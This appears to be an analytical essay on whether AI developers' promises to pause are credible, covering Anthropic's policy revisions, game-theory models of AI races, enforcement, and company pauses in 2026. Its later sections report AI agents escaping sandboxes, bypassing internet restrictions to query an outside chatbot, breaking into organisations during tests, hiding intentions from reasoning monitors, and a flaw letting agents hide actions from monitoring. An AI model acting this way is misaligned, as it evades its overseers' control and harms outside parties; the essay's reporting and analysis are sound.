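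Now suppose that Anthropic has no lead, because a rival will finish an equally powerful model next month. Under version 2.2, Anthropic must still stop for nine months and ends up about eight months behind. It can avoid stopping only by using the footnote, which applies only if the rival lacks equivalent protection and poses a serious risk to the world.

Under version 3.0, if Anthropic has strong evidence that this rival and any others at the same level are careful, it must delay until its own protection is as good as theirs. It doesn't have to delay if the rival is careless, or if Anthropic can't tell how careful the rival is. The second exception is probably the most important practical difference between the two versions, because companies are usually uncertain about what their rivals have not released, and the old promise applied despite such uncertainty.

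### Later versions and the threshold met in November

Readers of version 3.0 asked whether Anthropic could still pause in cases that Appendix A did not cover. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases to make its models safer. This states an intention but does not require Anthropic to pause. Anthropic said the change was a clarification because it had always been free to pause in these cases.

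Version 3.1 also redefined the automated research threshold. Anthropic would now meet it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if progress in AI capabilities doubled in pace, plausibly because of automation. For example, if computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is 9-fold. At double the pace, one year would bring two years' gains, or 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because it would not necessarily double the pace of progress.

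Version 3.1 compared the actual pace of progress with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 added a comparison with the fastest sustained progress Anthropic had seen before AI contributed significantly. If progress would by now have slowed to half its former speed without AI, and AI has restored that speed, the pace is double what it would otherwise have been but no faster than before. Anthropic says this would not meet the threshold, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating. The added comparison is reasonable if the aim is to detect the start of runaway recursive self-improvement. It also makes the trigger for a delay under Appendix A harder to reach.

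Outside reviewers soon questioned how the company had applied the new definition. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. On 5 November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by that date. Writing about a broader METR study in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as thinking that Anthropic seemed to have crossed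 it by November.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion within days. In a stock market filing of 10 November, quoted by Zinner, it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its current models. It was still evaluating the consequences. The filing did not name or date these future models, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is about to develop a highly capable model, as Appendix A defines the term.

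Even if it is, Appendix A may require nothing. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that American AI companies were rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That makes it hard for Anthropic to claim clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic did delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, but Amodei presented this as a choice to hold the company to a higher standard. The policy may also change again. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic was considering an update to preserve human control over the development of its models.

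### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Some press accounts made the new policy sound firmer than it was. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. But the promise lapses whenever Anthropic has neither clear evidence of a lead nor strong evidence that its competitors are careful, even if no competitor has released such a model.

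Critics complained that Anthropic went back on a promise others had relied on, and that the new policy is worse than the old one. These complaints are easy to confuse because many people made both, but either could be true without the other. A company can break a bad promise for good reasons, or weaken a policy that nobody had relied on.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, makes the first complaint at length. He argues that people relied on the earlier commitments, and that withdrawing them made it harder to trust Anthropic and harder for AI companies and governments to coordinate. Even if the original promises were a mistake, in his view, the company has to pay a price for breaking them. He gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance instead of quietly failing to comply when the time came.

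Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it had made the commitments and advocated the change, replied that making specific commitments had been a mistake and that aspirational goals were better. His reply defends the new policy but does little to answer people who had relied on the old one. Anthropic's better defence is that it had always intended the policy to be a living document. There is also no public evidence that it trained or deployed a model in breach of the pause clause while the clause was in force.

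Whether Anthropic broke its word therefore depends on what it had promised. If it promised to follow the current version of its policy, it kept its word. But a pause clause is useful to outsiders only if it still applies when stopping becomes hard, and Anthropic withdrew this one because it expected stopping to become hard. People who took "public commitment" to mean more than "current policy" read the words in their ordinary sense, and their complaint seems justified. They did have some warning, since earlier revisions had changed thresholds and safeguards, and the footnote about rivals was public.

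Another post by thezvi, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, addressed the second complaint. It judged the new text on its own merits and called it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can change the text at any time, and where it requires a "strong argument", the company decides which arguments are strong. He found the most value in the regular Risk Reports, the Roadmap and the need for senior approval of large advances. He also pointed out that if the industry-wide recommendations describe what safety requires, anything less from Anthropic is insufficient by its own account.

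He also cites Peter Wildeford and a commenter called aysja. Wildeford argued that if Anthropic fails to meet its own recommendations even while it is ahead, its experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed. Aysja objected to the argument from ambiguity, saying that if Anthropic can't reliably measure the capabilities that would trigger a pause, that is itself a sign that self-governance isn't working. The events of November support aysja's point, because Appendix A depends on which side of the threshold the company falls, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small for anyone to measure with confidence. The ambiguity Anthropic had complained of remains in the new policy, since its remaining promises to delay depend on a threshold at least as hard to measure.

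Version 3.0's pause clause is clearly weaker. It covers fewer kinds of danger, adds conditions that Anthropic can't easily verify, and lets Anthropic end a delay before the safety work is done. But version 3.0 is a better source of information. METR saw a private version of the August report and other internal data, and published its disagreement with Anthropic about the most important threshold, although Anthropic redacted some of the evidence.

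## Whether a promise to stop alone is credible when rivals continue

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause alone before it had to keep it. A promise is credible if whoever made it will still want to keep it when the time comes, or if someone can force them to. This idea owes much to the economist Thomas Schelling, whose *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) examined promises and threats between opponents who share an interest in avoiding disaster. Whether another developer would keep a promise to pause alone therefore depends on what it would lose by stopping and who could make it stop.

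Promises to pause are time-inconsistent, meaning that the best plan to announce in advance is not the best plan to carry out later. A developer gains the trust of staff, customers and officials as soon as it makes the promise, but gives up nothing until it has to stop. By then it already has most of the benefit, so even if the promise is sincere, anyone can foresee that the developer will be tempted to drop it.

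Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that the company saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. A developer loses the most by keeping such a promise when its rivals are moving fast. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund write that they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They also report one of Anthropic's reasons for the change, which was that crossing a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. A developer can therefore avoid a pause without openly breaking its promise.

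### Two developers and one prize

A simple game shows when a developer would want to keep its promise. Two equally capable developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each decides whether to pause or continue without knowing the other's choice. The numbers are illustrative.

Suppose two developers are competing for a prize worth 100. If both pause or both continue, each gets 50. If only one continues, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. The probability of a disaster is 0 if both pause, 0.18 if one continues and 0.20 if both do. A developer's expected payoff is its share of the prize minus the probability of disaster times L, where L is each developer's loss from a disaster. These probabilities pessimistically assume that a lone pause removes only a tenth of the risk, because the other developer will probably build the dangerous system anyway.

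With L = 100, the payoffs are:

| L = 100 | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A 50, B 50 | A 2, B 62 |
| A continues | A 62, B 2 | A 30, B 30 |

If B pauses, A gets 62 by continuing (80 − 0.18 × 100) and only 50 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 30 by continuing and 2 by pausing. A therefore continues whatever it expects B to do, and so does B in turn. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since each ends up with 30 when both could have had 50 by pausing. If A promised to pause, B would have no reason to believe it.

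A more costly disaster changes the game:

| L = 500 | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A 50, B 50 | A −70, B −10 |
| A continues | A −10, B −70 | A −50, B −50 |

A now does best by matching B. If B pauses, A gets 50 by pausing too and −10 by continuing. If B continues, A gets −50 by continuing too and −70 by pausing alone. Economists call this an assurance game, because each developer is willing to pause if it is sure enough that the other will.

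The boundaries between the cases follow from two comparisons. Against a rival that pauses, a developer gets 50 by pausing and 80 − 0.18L by continuing, so pausing is better once 0.18L exceeds 30, or L exceeds about 167. Against a rival that continues, it gets 20 − 0.18L by pausing and 50 − 0.20L by continuing, so pausing is better once 0.02L exceeds 30, or L exceeds 1,500. This gives three ranges:

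- **L below about 167:** continuing is always better for each developer (prisoner's dilemma).
- **L between about 167 and 1,500:** each does best by matching the other (assurance game).
- **L above 1,500:** pausing is always better, even alone.

L measures how much a developer minds a disaster, which can be far less than the harm to the world. A company that cares only about its owners' money can't lose much more than the company is worth, which in this game is well below 167, so it would always continue. For L to reach 1,500, the company's leaders would have to think a disaster fifteen times as bad as the whole prize is good. Someone who expects human extinction might well think so.

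In the middle range, whether a developer should pause depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to pause. With L = 500, it should pause if it puts that chance above one in four. With L = 200, the chance must be above 81%. If A can pause first, visibly and permanently, then at L = 500 B's best reply is to pause as well, and A gets 50. A promise to stop alone could then end the race. But if A misjudges B, and B's L is actually 100, B will continue and leave A with −70. A therefore has to know how much B fears a disaster, which is hard to learn from a company's public statements.

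The result changes if one developer's pause lowers the risk much more. Suppose the probability of disaster with only one developer continuing is 0.05, perhaps because competition had led both to skip tests. A developer whose rival pauses now does better by continuing if L is below 600 (30 ÷ 0.05), while one whose rival continues does better by pausing if L is above 200 (30 ÷ 0.15). Between 200 and 600, each developer does best by doing the opposite of the other, as in the game of chicken. At L = 500, a developer whose rival continues gets −5 by pausing and −50 by continuing, so its promise to stop alone is credible. Its rival has no reason to pause too, since it gets 55 by continuing alone and would get 50 if both paused. This kind of game arises whenever a single pause removes more than half of the risk.

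### What other models of AI races add

In the best-known formal model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

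In this model, only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster, so a careful team that loses has done nothing to reduce it. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the enmity between teams and *n* is the number of teams. With two teams, full enmity (*e* = 1) and μ = 2, both take full precautions and there is no risk. With four teams, safety falls to 0.5 and the chance of disaster rises to 50%, but halving the enmity brings the risk back to zero.

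The risk is higher when teams know each other's capabilities. For two teams with the same values, the formulas put it at 33% if each team knows only its own capability and about 42% if both teams know each other's as well. With full information, the leading team's safety equals its lead over the next team divided by *e*, up to the same maximum, so a leader can be careful only in proportion to its lead. Anthropic's remaining promise to delay follows a similar logic, because it lasts only while the company believes it has a significant lead.

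However, the teams can't pause, and a disaster is never worse for them than victory by their bitterest rival. The model therefore leaves out cases where fear of disaster is strong enough to stop a race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) leaves out even more. It defines each side's security as its own capability minus a weighted amount of its opponent's, on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and misaligned AI a future one. A side that pauses alone therefore loses security, and every side cuts safety to the minimum. This result is inevitable because the formula subtracts nothing for a disaster.

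Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model rival states for which the harm from a catastrophe can exceed the value of winning. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of experts, and that pausing carries none. Their results include counterparts of the three ranges in the worked game. Because one state can be ahead of the other, they also find a fourth outcome, "Subversion", in which the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Pausing alone can therefore be in a leader's own interest, even if it knows that its rival will take advantage. In their model, a smaller reward for winning and moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence both make pausing more attractive.

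In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. A disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm's capability rises above the currently safe level, and more likely the further it rises. When the risk is low, the firms can only race. When it is intermediate, they may race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects. When it is high, pacing is the only stable choice of the two simple strategies the paper compares.

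This resembles the worked game except when the risk is low. The worked game has a fixed prize, so both developers lose by racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, progress by both firms raises both firms' profits, and when the risk is low they both earn more by racing than by pacing. The firms then face no dilemma, but racing may still be bad for the public, because each firm counts only its own lost profits. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game with the same feature. Before accounting for disaster, two players who always choose the unsafe option expect a payoff of 68 each, compared with 59 each for two who always play safe. Racing makes them both worse off only if the risk that each accumulates exceeds about 13%.

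Fudenberg and Koh also calculate how much a firm loses by slowing down alone. In one example at an intermediate level of risk, a firm with a small lead slows until its rival catches up and then resumes racing, while the rival races throughout. The leader's expected profits are about 1.5% lower than if it had never slowed (0.3396 against 0.3448, per unit of its initial profits). The figure depends on the numbers they chose, but it shows that a brief lone slowdown can reduce profits only slightly. At high risk, the leader gains by slowing briefly even if its rival never slows.

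The two models differ on the effect of information about rivals. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing more about rivals usually raises the risk, while Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. In the older model, each team chooses its precautions once, so knowing that a rival is close only encourages it to take risks. In the newer one, firms can respond to each other, so a firm has less to gain from speeding up if it expects its rival to notice. Real developers make these decisions repeatedly, so the newer model is probably the better guide on this question.

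### Would the least careful set the pace?

A developer that could keep a promise to stop alone might still have good reason not to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that a lone pause could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. The company adds that this situation has not yet arisen. Its argument has three premises and a conclusion:

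1. If a careful developer pauses alone, its rivals will continue.
2. It will then lose its place at the frontier.
3. A careful developer at the frontier lowers the total risk by more than its own work adds.
4. A lone pause therefore raises the total risk.

In the worked game, the conclusion means that disaster is more likely when one developer pauses than when both continue, say with a probability of 0.22 rather than 0.20. If its rival continues, a developer then gets 20 − 0.22L by pausing and 50 − 0.20L by continuing. Continuing is better for every value of L, so stopping alone would never be justified, however great the danger. An argument for such a strong conclusion needs good evidence for each premise.

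Rivals will continue if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, but might not if they are in an assurance game. There is some evidence that developers follow one another. According to Williams and Freund, eleven other companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one. But publishing a document costs far less than stopping work, and companies probably copy one another more readily when doing so saves money. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will now cite Anthropic's retreat as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

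Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts companies with the scientists who agreed on precautions for new DNA technologies at the 1975 Asilomar conference. It argues that commercial rivals rarely hold back, citing Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. It also reports that President Trump rejected calls for an AI slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. The heads of OpenAI and xAI endorsed Amodei's September 2026 call for companies to slow down, but he was asking for a slowdown that rivals would join. It seems likely that at least one serious rival would continue.

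Whether a developer that pauses alone loses its place depends on how long it stops and how much of its work it stops. A company with a three-month lead would still be ahead after a six-week pause, but it would fall behind after a nine-month pause unless its rivals had trouble of their own. Pausing a single training run also sets a developer back less than pausing all research.

A company that falls behind can also still do some safety research. It keeps its staff and its existing models, and it can study many dangers in those models. But it may lose the income that pays for this research, and it could not study dangers that appear only in the most capable models. The premise is therefore plausible for a long and broad pause, which Anthropic's old promise could have required, but weak for a short one.

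The premise that the developer's presence lowers the risk is the hardest to support. A careful developer at the frontier can discover safety methods that others adopt, set an example, and advise governments with authority. But its models could also be stolen or escape control, and its progress pushes rivals to hurry. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding another team usually raises the risk, though this is only partial evidence because the teams in the model don't produce safety research that others can use. Nobody can observe whether the AI industry would have been more dangerous without Anthropic.

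Every developer can also believe that it is the careful one. If they all accept the argument on that basis, they will all continue, including those that are wrong. Competition may also make a careful developer less careful. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern is probably genuine, but argues that it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he is not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. If Karpf is right, Anthropic's presence at the frontier will do the least to reduce risk when doing so would cost the company the most money.

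Supporters of a lone pause have three main replies. One is that stopping sends a signal, because a company that gives up revenue shows that it believes its own warnings. Williams and Freund think that a pause could have spurred action on the collective problem, whereas a report that calls the risk unacceptable and still defends deployment will not have the same effect. The signal would matter most in an assurance game, where rivals are willing to stop but doubt each other. Rivals could still suspect that the company had stopped because of technical trouble, so it would have to show them some of the evidence that alarmed it.

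Another reply is that a pause puts pressure on governments. Williams and Freund argue that if competition is the real problem, Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation than it seems to have done so far. A leading company that stopped would give officials better evidence of danger than one that lobbied and kept going. Trump's response to the September appeal suggests that the US government might worry about China instead. The pressure would also have to work before the company lost its lead.

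The remaining reply is that a developer that stops at least doesn't add to the race. In the worked game, a lone pause lowers the probability of disaster from 0.20 to 0.18 and transfers 30 from the pausing developer to its rival. Since the lower risk matters to everyone else and the transfer hardly does, society should welcome a lone pause that lowers the risk even slightly, even when pausing is against the developer's own interest. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most advanced firm's capability creates risk, so the leader's pause lowers the risk until its rival catches up, while a pause by the firm behind has no direct effect. This reply is convincing if the premise about the developer's presence is false, but if the premise is true, the pause does harm. The available evidence doesn't settle which is the case.

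### What could force a developer to stop

A penalty for breaking the promise could make a developer pause even if it would rather continue. The worked game gives a rough estimate of how large that penalty would have to be. At L = 100, a developer whose rival continues gets 30 by continuing and 2 by pausing, so pausing becomes the better choice only if the penalty exceeds 28, more than a quarter of the prize.

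#### Reputation and staff

Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of Responsible Scaling Policies in 2023, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards. He says a sense that it would be embarrassing to fall short was enough for this, without ironclad commitments. Embarrassment may well be enough to make a company build a filter on time, but it is much less likely to make one give up a quarter of the market, and it has no effect on a breach that nobody outside the company can see. A company can also rewrite its promise in advance and take the criticism all at once, as Anthropic did.

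Employees can see more than the public because Anthropic's current policy requires it to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 of them. Staff can also report suspected breaches anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use contracts that would stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Staff could expose a secret breach, and enough resignations could slow a project. But they can't order a training run to stop, and they can only report breaches of the policy in force at the time.

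#### Boards and trusts

A board has the legal authority to stop work, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can call for outside reviews. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board only has to consult the trust before approving them. The people bound by the promise can therefore release themselves from it. The promise would be stronger if weakening it required the consent of someone with no stake in the company's growth, or if any weaker version took effect only after a long delay.

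#### Outside audit

About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The review doesn't cover whether the company's decisions were safe. An auditor can discover and publicly report that a company skipped a required step, but can't stop the work.

Karpf doubts that auditors will stay independent without legal backing. He compares evaluators who work inside AI companies to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, and predicts that those who earn a fraction of what the companies' staff earn will end up applying for jobs at those companies. This is a real risk, but METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in November, which shows that an evaluator without legal powers can still contradict the company that gave it access.

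#### Investors

Investors have power over a developer, but mostly use it against pausing. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports the argument that the investors and computing providers behind billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. A stock market listing may increase this pressure. Homeland Security News Wire describes Anthropic and OpenAI as competing for dominance before listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

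A stock market listing could make a promise to pause more credible in one respect. In the United States, shareholders can sue a listed company that has misled them about something important, so it would be risky for the company to claim to follow a pause clause while ignoring it. But shareholders would be suing over the money they lost, and they would have no obvious claim if the company openly changed its policy first. Some might even object to a pause that lowered the share price.

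#### California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, has required a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If a developer put a pause clause in that framework and then ignored it, the state could act. The law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains that the Attorney General may seek up to $1 million per violation and that whistleblowers can sue over retaliation.

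A $1 million fine is a thousandth of the cost of a billion-dollar training run, far below the penalty needed in the worked game. An official finding that the company broke the law would probably hurt it more than the fine. The larger limitation is that the developer writes the framework itself, and it has to describe its thresholds and safeguards but doesn't have to promise to stop.

A company may also file a weaker document than the one it advertises. Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. In the same announcement, it praised the law for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic openly withdrew its promise to pause. SB 53 did not prevent this because the promise was in the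 voluntary policy.

OpenAI has made the same division. Its Frontier Governance Framework covers smaller disasters than its Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. It also says that a model with acceptable risk may be approved for continued development, which implies that other models should not be, but OpenAI explicitly promises to halt training only in the Preparedness Framework. The Governance Framework refers to the stricter Preparedness Framework, so a regulator might try to argue that both count under the California law, but OpenAI describes only the Governance Framework as its framework under that law.

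The same document is OpenAI's public summary of the fuller safety framework it keeps under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. OpenAI says it will write and carry out a corrective plan if it finds that it has not followed the Code, and will update its report on a model if its grounds for accepting the model's risks no longer hold. These duties could force a company to reconsider a model it has already released. They are less useful for a model still in training, because the framework mainly covers externally deployed models and only some internal uses.

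Lawmakers could make every published safety commitment enforceable, but companies would then have a reason to publish fewer commitments or vaguer ones. Keeping voluntary policies separate from legal requirements lets a developer set goals that it might miss without breaking the law. But the developer can then choose whether to follow a pause clause that appears only in its voluntary policy.

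## The pauses and delays that companies made in 2026

Developers are legally free to decide whether to stop, yet in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped several kinds of work without waiting for rivals. Most of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents in which its models got around their restrictions, and the pauses whose length it has disclosed each lasted two weeks or less. Anthropic kept one model from general release for about four months and delayed the pretraining of another by at least six weeks.

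### OpenAI's stops in July and August

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then barred its frontier models from research-cluster jobs that let them execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI wrote that it restored a more restricted way of executing code "fairly quickly" and then reviewed the affected jobs one by one, so some resumed before others. It also disclosed in July that it had restricted internal use of a long-horizon model, built to work by itself on long tasks.

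OpenAI then paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models "intended for deployment". Under this wording, it could continue RL training on models it did not plan to release, and it did not mention pausing pretraining. It used the two weeks to strengthen its research environments, test them with simulated attacks and extend its monitoring. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, after it had resumed this training under tighter controls, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*. Nobody outside the company could therefore have observed the pause as it happened.

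Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. He also wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety work.

OpenAI's largest planned RL run remained on hold after the two weeks. Smaller training runs and tests continued, and OpenAI wanted them to show how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked before it went ahead. It published no standard that the results had to meet. On 28 August, ten days after the announcement, OpenAI restarted a large RL run after changes to its training environments, according to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). The length of the delay is unknown because OpenAI never published its planned start date.

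The Straits Times describes the held run as the one that would produce Astra. This is probably wrong, or at least incomplete, because OpenAI was already testing Astra in early August and was preparing to release it four days after restarting the run. The run may have been meant for a later version of Astra or its successor.

The same article points out a weakness in the safeguards that allowed training to resume. They depend partly on monitoring a model's reasoning, but OpenAI found in 2025 that a model can learn to hide its intentions in its reasoning if it knows it is being monitored.

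### Astra and the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is the clearest case in 2026 of a company applying a published pause clause. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it had concluded the night before, based on its own tests and the judgment of experts, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration that it planned to delay the release.

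Part of Astra's development continued. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that some of Astra's training and testing met its new security requirements, while "a significant number" of other jobs remained paused. Each paused job could restart once staff had moved it to a more secure environment, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. It did not estimate a completion date.

OpenAI's framework calls for a halt at the Critical level until the company has specified suitable safeguards. In August OpenAI slowed down before it had given Astra that rating, which was more cautious than the framework required. It announced the rating and the safeguards together on 1 September, so there was no publicly known period in which Astra was rated Critical and all work on it had stopped. A company that prepares its safeguards before it announces a rating can satisfy this clause without halting, and that may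 be the best outcome if the safeguards work.

The tests gave good reason for caution. *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* describes one in which Astra attacked a specially protected browser. After the browser opened a web file, Astra escaped the browser's isolation and ran commands on the underlying computer. In another test, Astra combined several flaws in a protected operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

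OpenAI released Astra in September but limited its most advanced cyber capabilities to a handful of partners, as Fortune (2026) reported. Outsiders could see that the model was not on sale in August, but they can't tell whether the clause delayed the release by a month, a week or not at all, because OpenAI had given no release date before the delay.

### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted the large RL run, one of its agents bypassed its internet restrictions during training. The agent was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the agent found it could still reach the public internet through the system that translates web addresses, and used this to send questions to an outside chatbot. After a test question about the capital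 of France, it sent 18 more. Fourteen contained clues to the task it was working on, and four asked how to get further access to the web.

In its safety case for the run, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption proved false. The run did not stop automatically, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert. In August, OpenAI had said that its teams should pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false.

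OpenAI then decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model. "With tool-use" could apply only to inference or to all three activities. If it applies to all three, pretraining could have continued, since a model uses no tools while it learns to predict text. The announcement of the restart supports this reading. In The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI says it "resumed reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference" on 1 October, and doesn't mention pretraining. The word "internal" suggests that customers could use the released models throughout.

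OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days. Eleven days before 1 October is 20 September, the day of the incident. But OpenAI stopped the affected run first and decided to pause the others later, so most of its models may have been idle for less than 11 days.

OpenAI had decided not to restart until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested its defences further with simulated attacks. Teams of AI agents ran these attacks and found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Some agents escaped their environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed what the agents found and wrote that no remaining route was both trivially easy to exploit and hidden from its monitors. It never resumed training the model involved in the incident, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

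These tests are good evidence that the pause was useful, since OpenAI found and repaired weaknesses it might otherwise have missed. They are weaker evidence that it was safe to restart, because OpenAI designed the tests, judged the results and decided when it had done enough. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, described vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One vulnerability could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

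OpenAI disclosed the restart only on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. Until then, anyone relying on its public statements would have thought that its most capable models were still paused, and a rival that had paused in response would have stayed paused while OpenAI trained. OpenAI had never promised to announce the restart, but a reciprocal pause could not work without such a promise.

On 28 September, with the training pause still in force, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. No training accident forced the decision, and OpenAI announced no end date. Outsiders can confirm that a model is not on the market, but not whether the company's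 own staff are using it.

### The models Anthropic held back

Anthropic had delayed a release for safety reasons before. In February 2025 its safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to be released, might help someone make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), relaying a Bloomberg report, says that he ordered further tests, even though competitors were rushing to release their own models and he was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at over $61 billion. Amodei called the decision painful. The tests took nearly a week and showed that the model was less capable than feared, and Anthropic released it.

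The delay of Mythos in 2026 was much longer. Tech Trenches, a blog sceptical of AI companies' warnings, cites a post from October in which Amodei said that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June. He thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Anthropic announced Mythos in April but restricted access because it considered the model too dangerous for the public. An unauthorised group still gained access on the day of the announcement.

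Anthropic's four-month release delay was longer than any of the year's known training pauses, and the company probably gave up a lot of revenue. But a company that delays a release mainly loses its commercial lead, since its own researchers can usually keep using the model. If rivals keep working at their usual speed, they get closer to selling an equally good product, but not necessarily to matching what Anthropic has in its laboratory.

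Anthropic also stopped some training and testing in the summer. On 30 July it disclosed that a review of 141,000 test runs had found that Claude had broken into three organisations. At the end of August it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations. It said it had also paused its riskier RL environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks, while other RL training could continue.

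By November, Anthropic was also holding back some newer models from general release until it had improved its classifiers, the filters that detect misuse. Tech Trenches points out that the company still released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, in the meantime.

### The delay of Anthropic's next pretraining run

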